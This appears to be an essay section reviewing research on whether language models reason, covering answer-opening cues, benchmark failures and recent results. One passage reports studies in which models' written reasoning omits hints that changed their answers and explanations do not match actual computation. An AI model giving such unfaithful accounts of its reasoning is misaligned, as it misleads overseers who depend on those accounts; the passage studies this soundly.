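In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) raised the MATH-500 score of Olmo-3-7B, a base model with open training data, from 42% to 78% without changing any weights. They made the model begin every answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%.

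They chose this opening without using an answer key. For each of 20 likely openings, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems, then picked the opening whose answers had the lowest entropy. Low output entropy was associated with high accuracy, as in the successful entropy-training experiments.

Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to begin this way by itself, raising the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The base model and the reinforcement-trained model differed most in the first two tokens. After that, they gave similar probabilities when continuing the same text. Like the random-reward experiments, this supports the view that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from eliciting abilities the base model already has.

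"Okay" has this effect because it opened 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in the later part of Olmo's pre-training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout those data and retrained the model from an earlier point. When its answers opened with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2%. A model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% with that opening, and had responded to one problem by inventing another about chicken nuggets. Opening with "Okay" gave 38.3%. The 37.2% and 38.3% scores are lower than before because these models had much less training.

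The opening causes the working but isn't a reason for it, just as being told "chicken" isn't a reason to check one's algebra. In Dretske's terms, the training data are the structuring cause of the connection between the opening and the working. But this doesn't show that the working isn't reasoning. A school bell can make pupils start doing sums, and they may still do them properly. The timing of the opening also matters. "Okay" helped at the start of the first or second paragraph but lowered accuracy when it came later.

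Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried, and they warn that more elaborate training may add abilities that a cue can't bring out. Starting with "Problem" made the model's activations more like those for texts about how to reason, but the model then solved only 6.3% of the problems, so this similarity can be misleading.

### Does the working produce the answer?

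Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which a model's explanation didn't match its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One computed an approximate sum, near 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5. Together these give 95. But when the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

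The model had learned from human explanations how to explain addition, and had separately learned how to add. Its explanation, like the reasons given for "sugar cube", came too late to affect the answer.

The steps a model writes before its answer can affect that answer but may still leave out something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written steps in about 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. In the other cases, the written steps may have contributed to the answer, but they didn't fully explain it. This supports Nwadike and colleagues' proposal to test written steps by changing them.

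"Faithfulness" has another meaning in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025), which calls a response faithful if it contains the required facts and rules in the order of the strategy that the prompt requested. A response could meet this definition even if the model reached its answer some other way.

### Failures on simple problems

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many studies in which language models failed at tasks that people find easy. Models can change their answers when somebody rewords a question or reorders its information without changing the logic. Old information also interferes with the use of newer information much more in models than in people. The survey reports some progress on questions about what other people believe. GPT-3 mostly failed these, while GPT-4o and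 o1-mini could solve many standard versions but still made errors after small changes.

The survey explicitly leaves open whether models reason as people do. Many of the failures resemble human biases, such as giving too much weight to the first number mentioned, and people with these biases still reason. Sensitivity to wording is clearer evidence that a model isn't responding to reasons, but a system can respond to reasons in some cases and not in others.

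In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested models on arithmetic in which the usual meanings of words could interfere. They told the models that certain words stood for digits and symbols, then gave them sums written in those words. In one case, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =, so the correct response was 40896, not "Paris". Each model answered five sums ten times at each level. The table shows the share of correct totals.

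| What the symbols looked like | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine capacity to reason. Their results for GPT-4o and r1 show that irrelevant meanings can seriously interfere with a simple task. But o1 got every sum right until the last level, where it got 94% right. A model that nearly always ignores the misleading question can presumably separate symbols from their usual meanings. People are also slower to name the colour of ink when the word spells another colour, but that doesn't mean they can't recognise colours. It is also a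 strange coincidence that GPT-4o and r1 have identical scores at four of the five levels. All four models date from January 2025 or earlier.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A better-known test used puzzles that researchers can make harder by adding pieces. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, didn't help much.

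In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs it takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test penalised models for the length of the answer, and that the models could write a short program to generate the moves. He also pointed out that some of the puzzles about pairs of people crossing a river had no solution.

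*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), supports each side on a different puzzle. When tested only on solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, and the length of the answer alone couldn't explain why.

A failure on a long puzzle doesn't show that a model lacks the method. On Nwadike and colleagues' measures, a model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would score 99% for valid steps but only about 8% for fully valid solutions to a 255-move puzzle, because it has to get every move right. The second score shows that the model is unreliable and doesn't correct its slips, which matters to its users, but people also make mistakes when they repeat a simple procedure hundreds of times.

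### What newer models can do

Newer models have overcome some of the older failures. McGinness and Baumgartner tested models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on the same kind of true-or-false logic problem, which took up to three steps and included some irrelevant statements. The premises were false in the real world, so a model might have to reason from the claim that all cats are reptiles. GPT-4 was clearly the best of the 2023 models, and specific instructions and examples improved its accuracy. By June 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect.

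These models followed the premises even when the premises contradicted what usually appears in their training text. A model that relied only on what usually appears there should do badly on such problems, so the result supports the view that these models respond to reasons, at least for short arguments. The benchmark generates new problems on demand, and a check found no sign that leaked problems explained the large models' results. McGinness and Baumgartner nevertheless say that the models "imitate" reasoning.

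Models now solve mathematical problems that are difficult even for experts. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026), the best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since reached 97.6% on a corrected version. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. These proofs meet Nwadike and colleagues' standard for valid steps, but they don't show how the model found those steps.

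ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Some of what looked like a limit of the model was therefore a limit of how it kept track of its earlier steps. This fits Nwadike and colleagues' account, in which reasoning can take place in the running model and its notes together.
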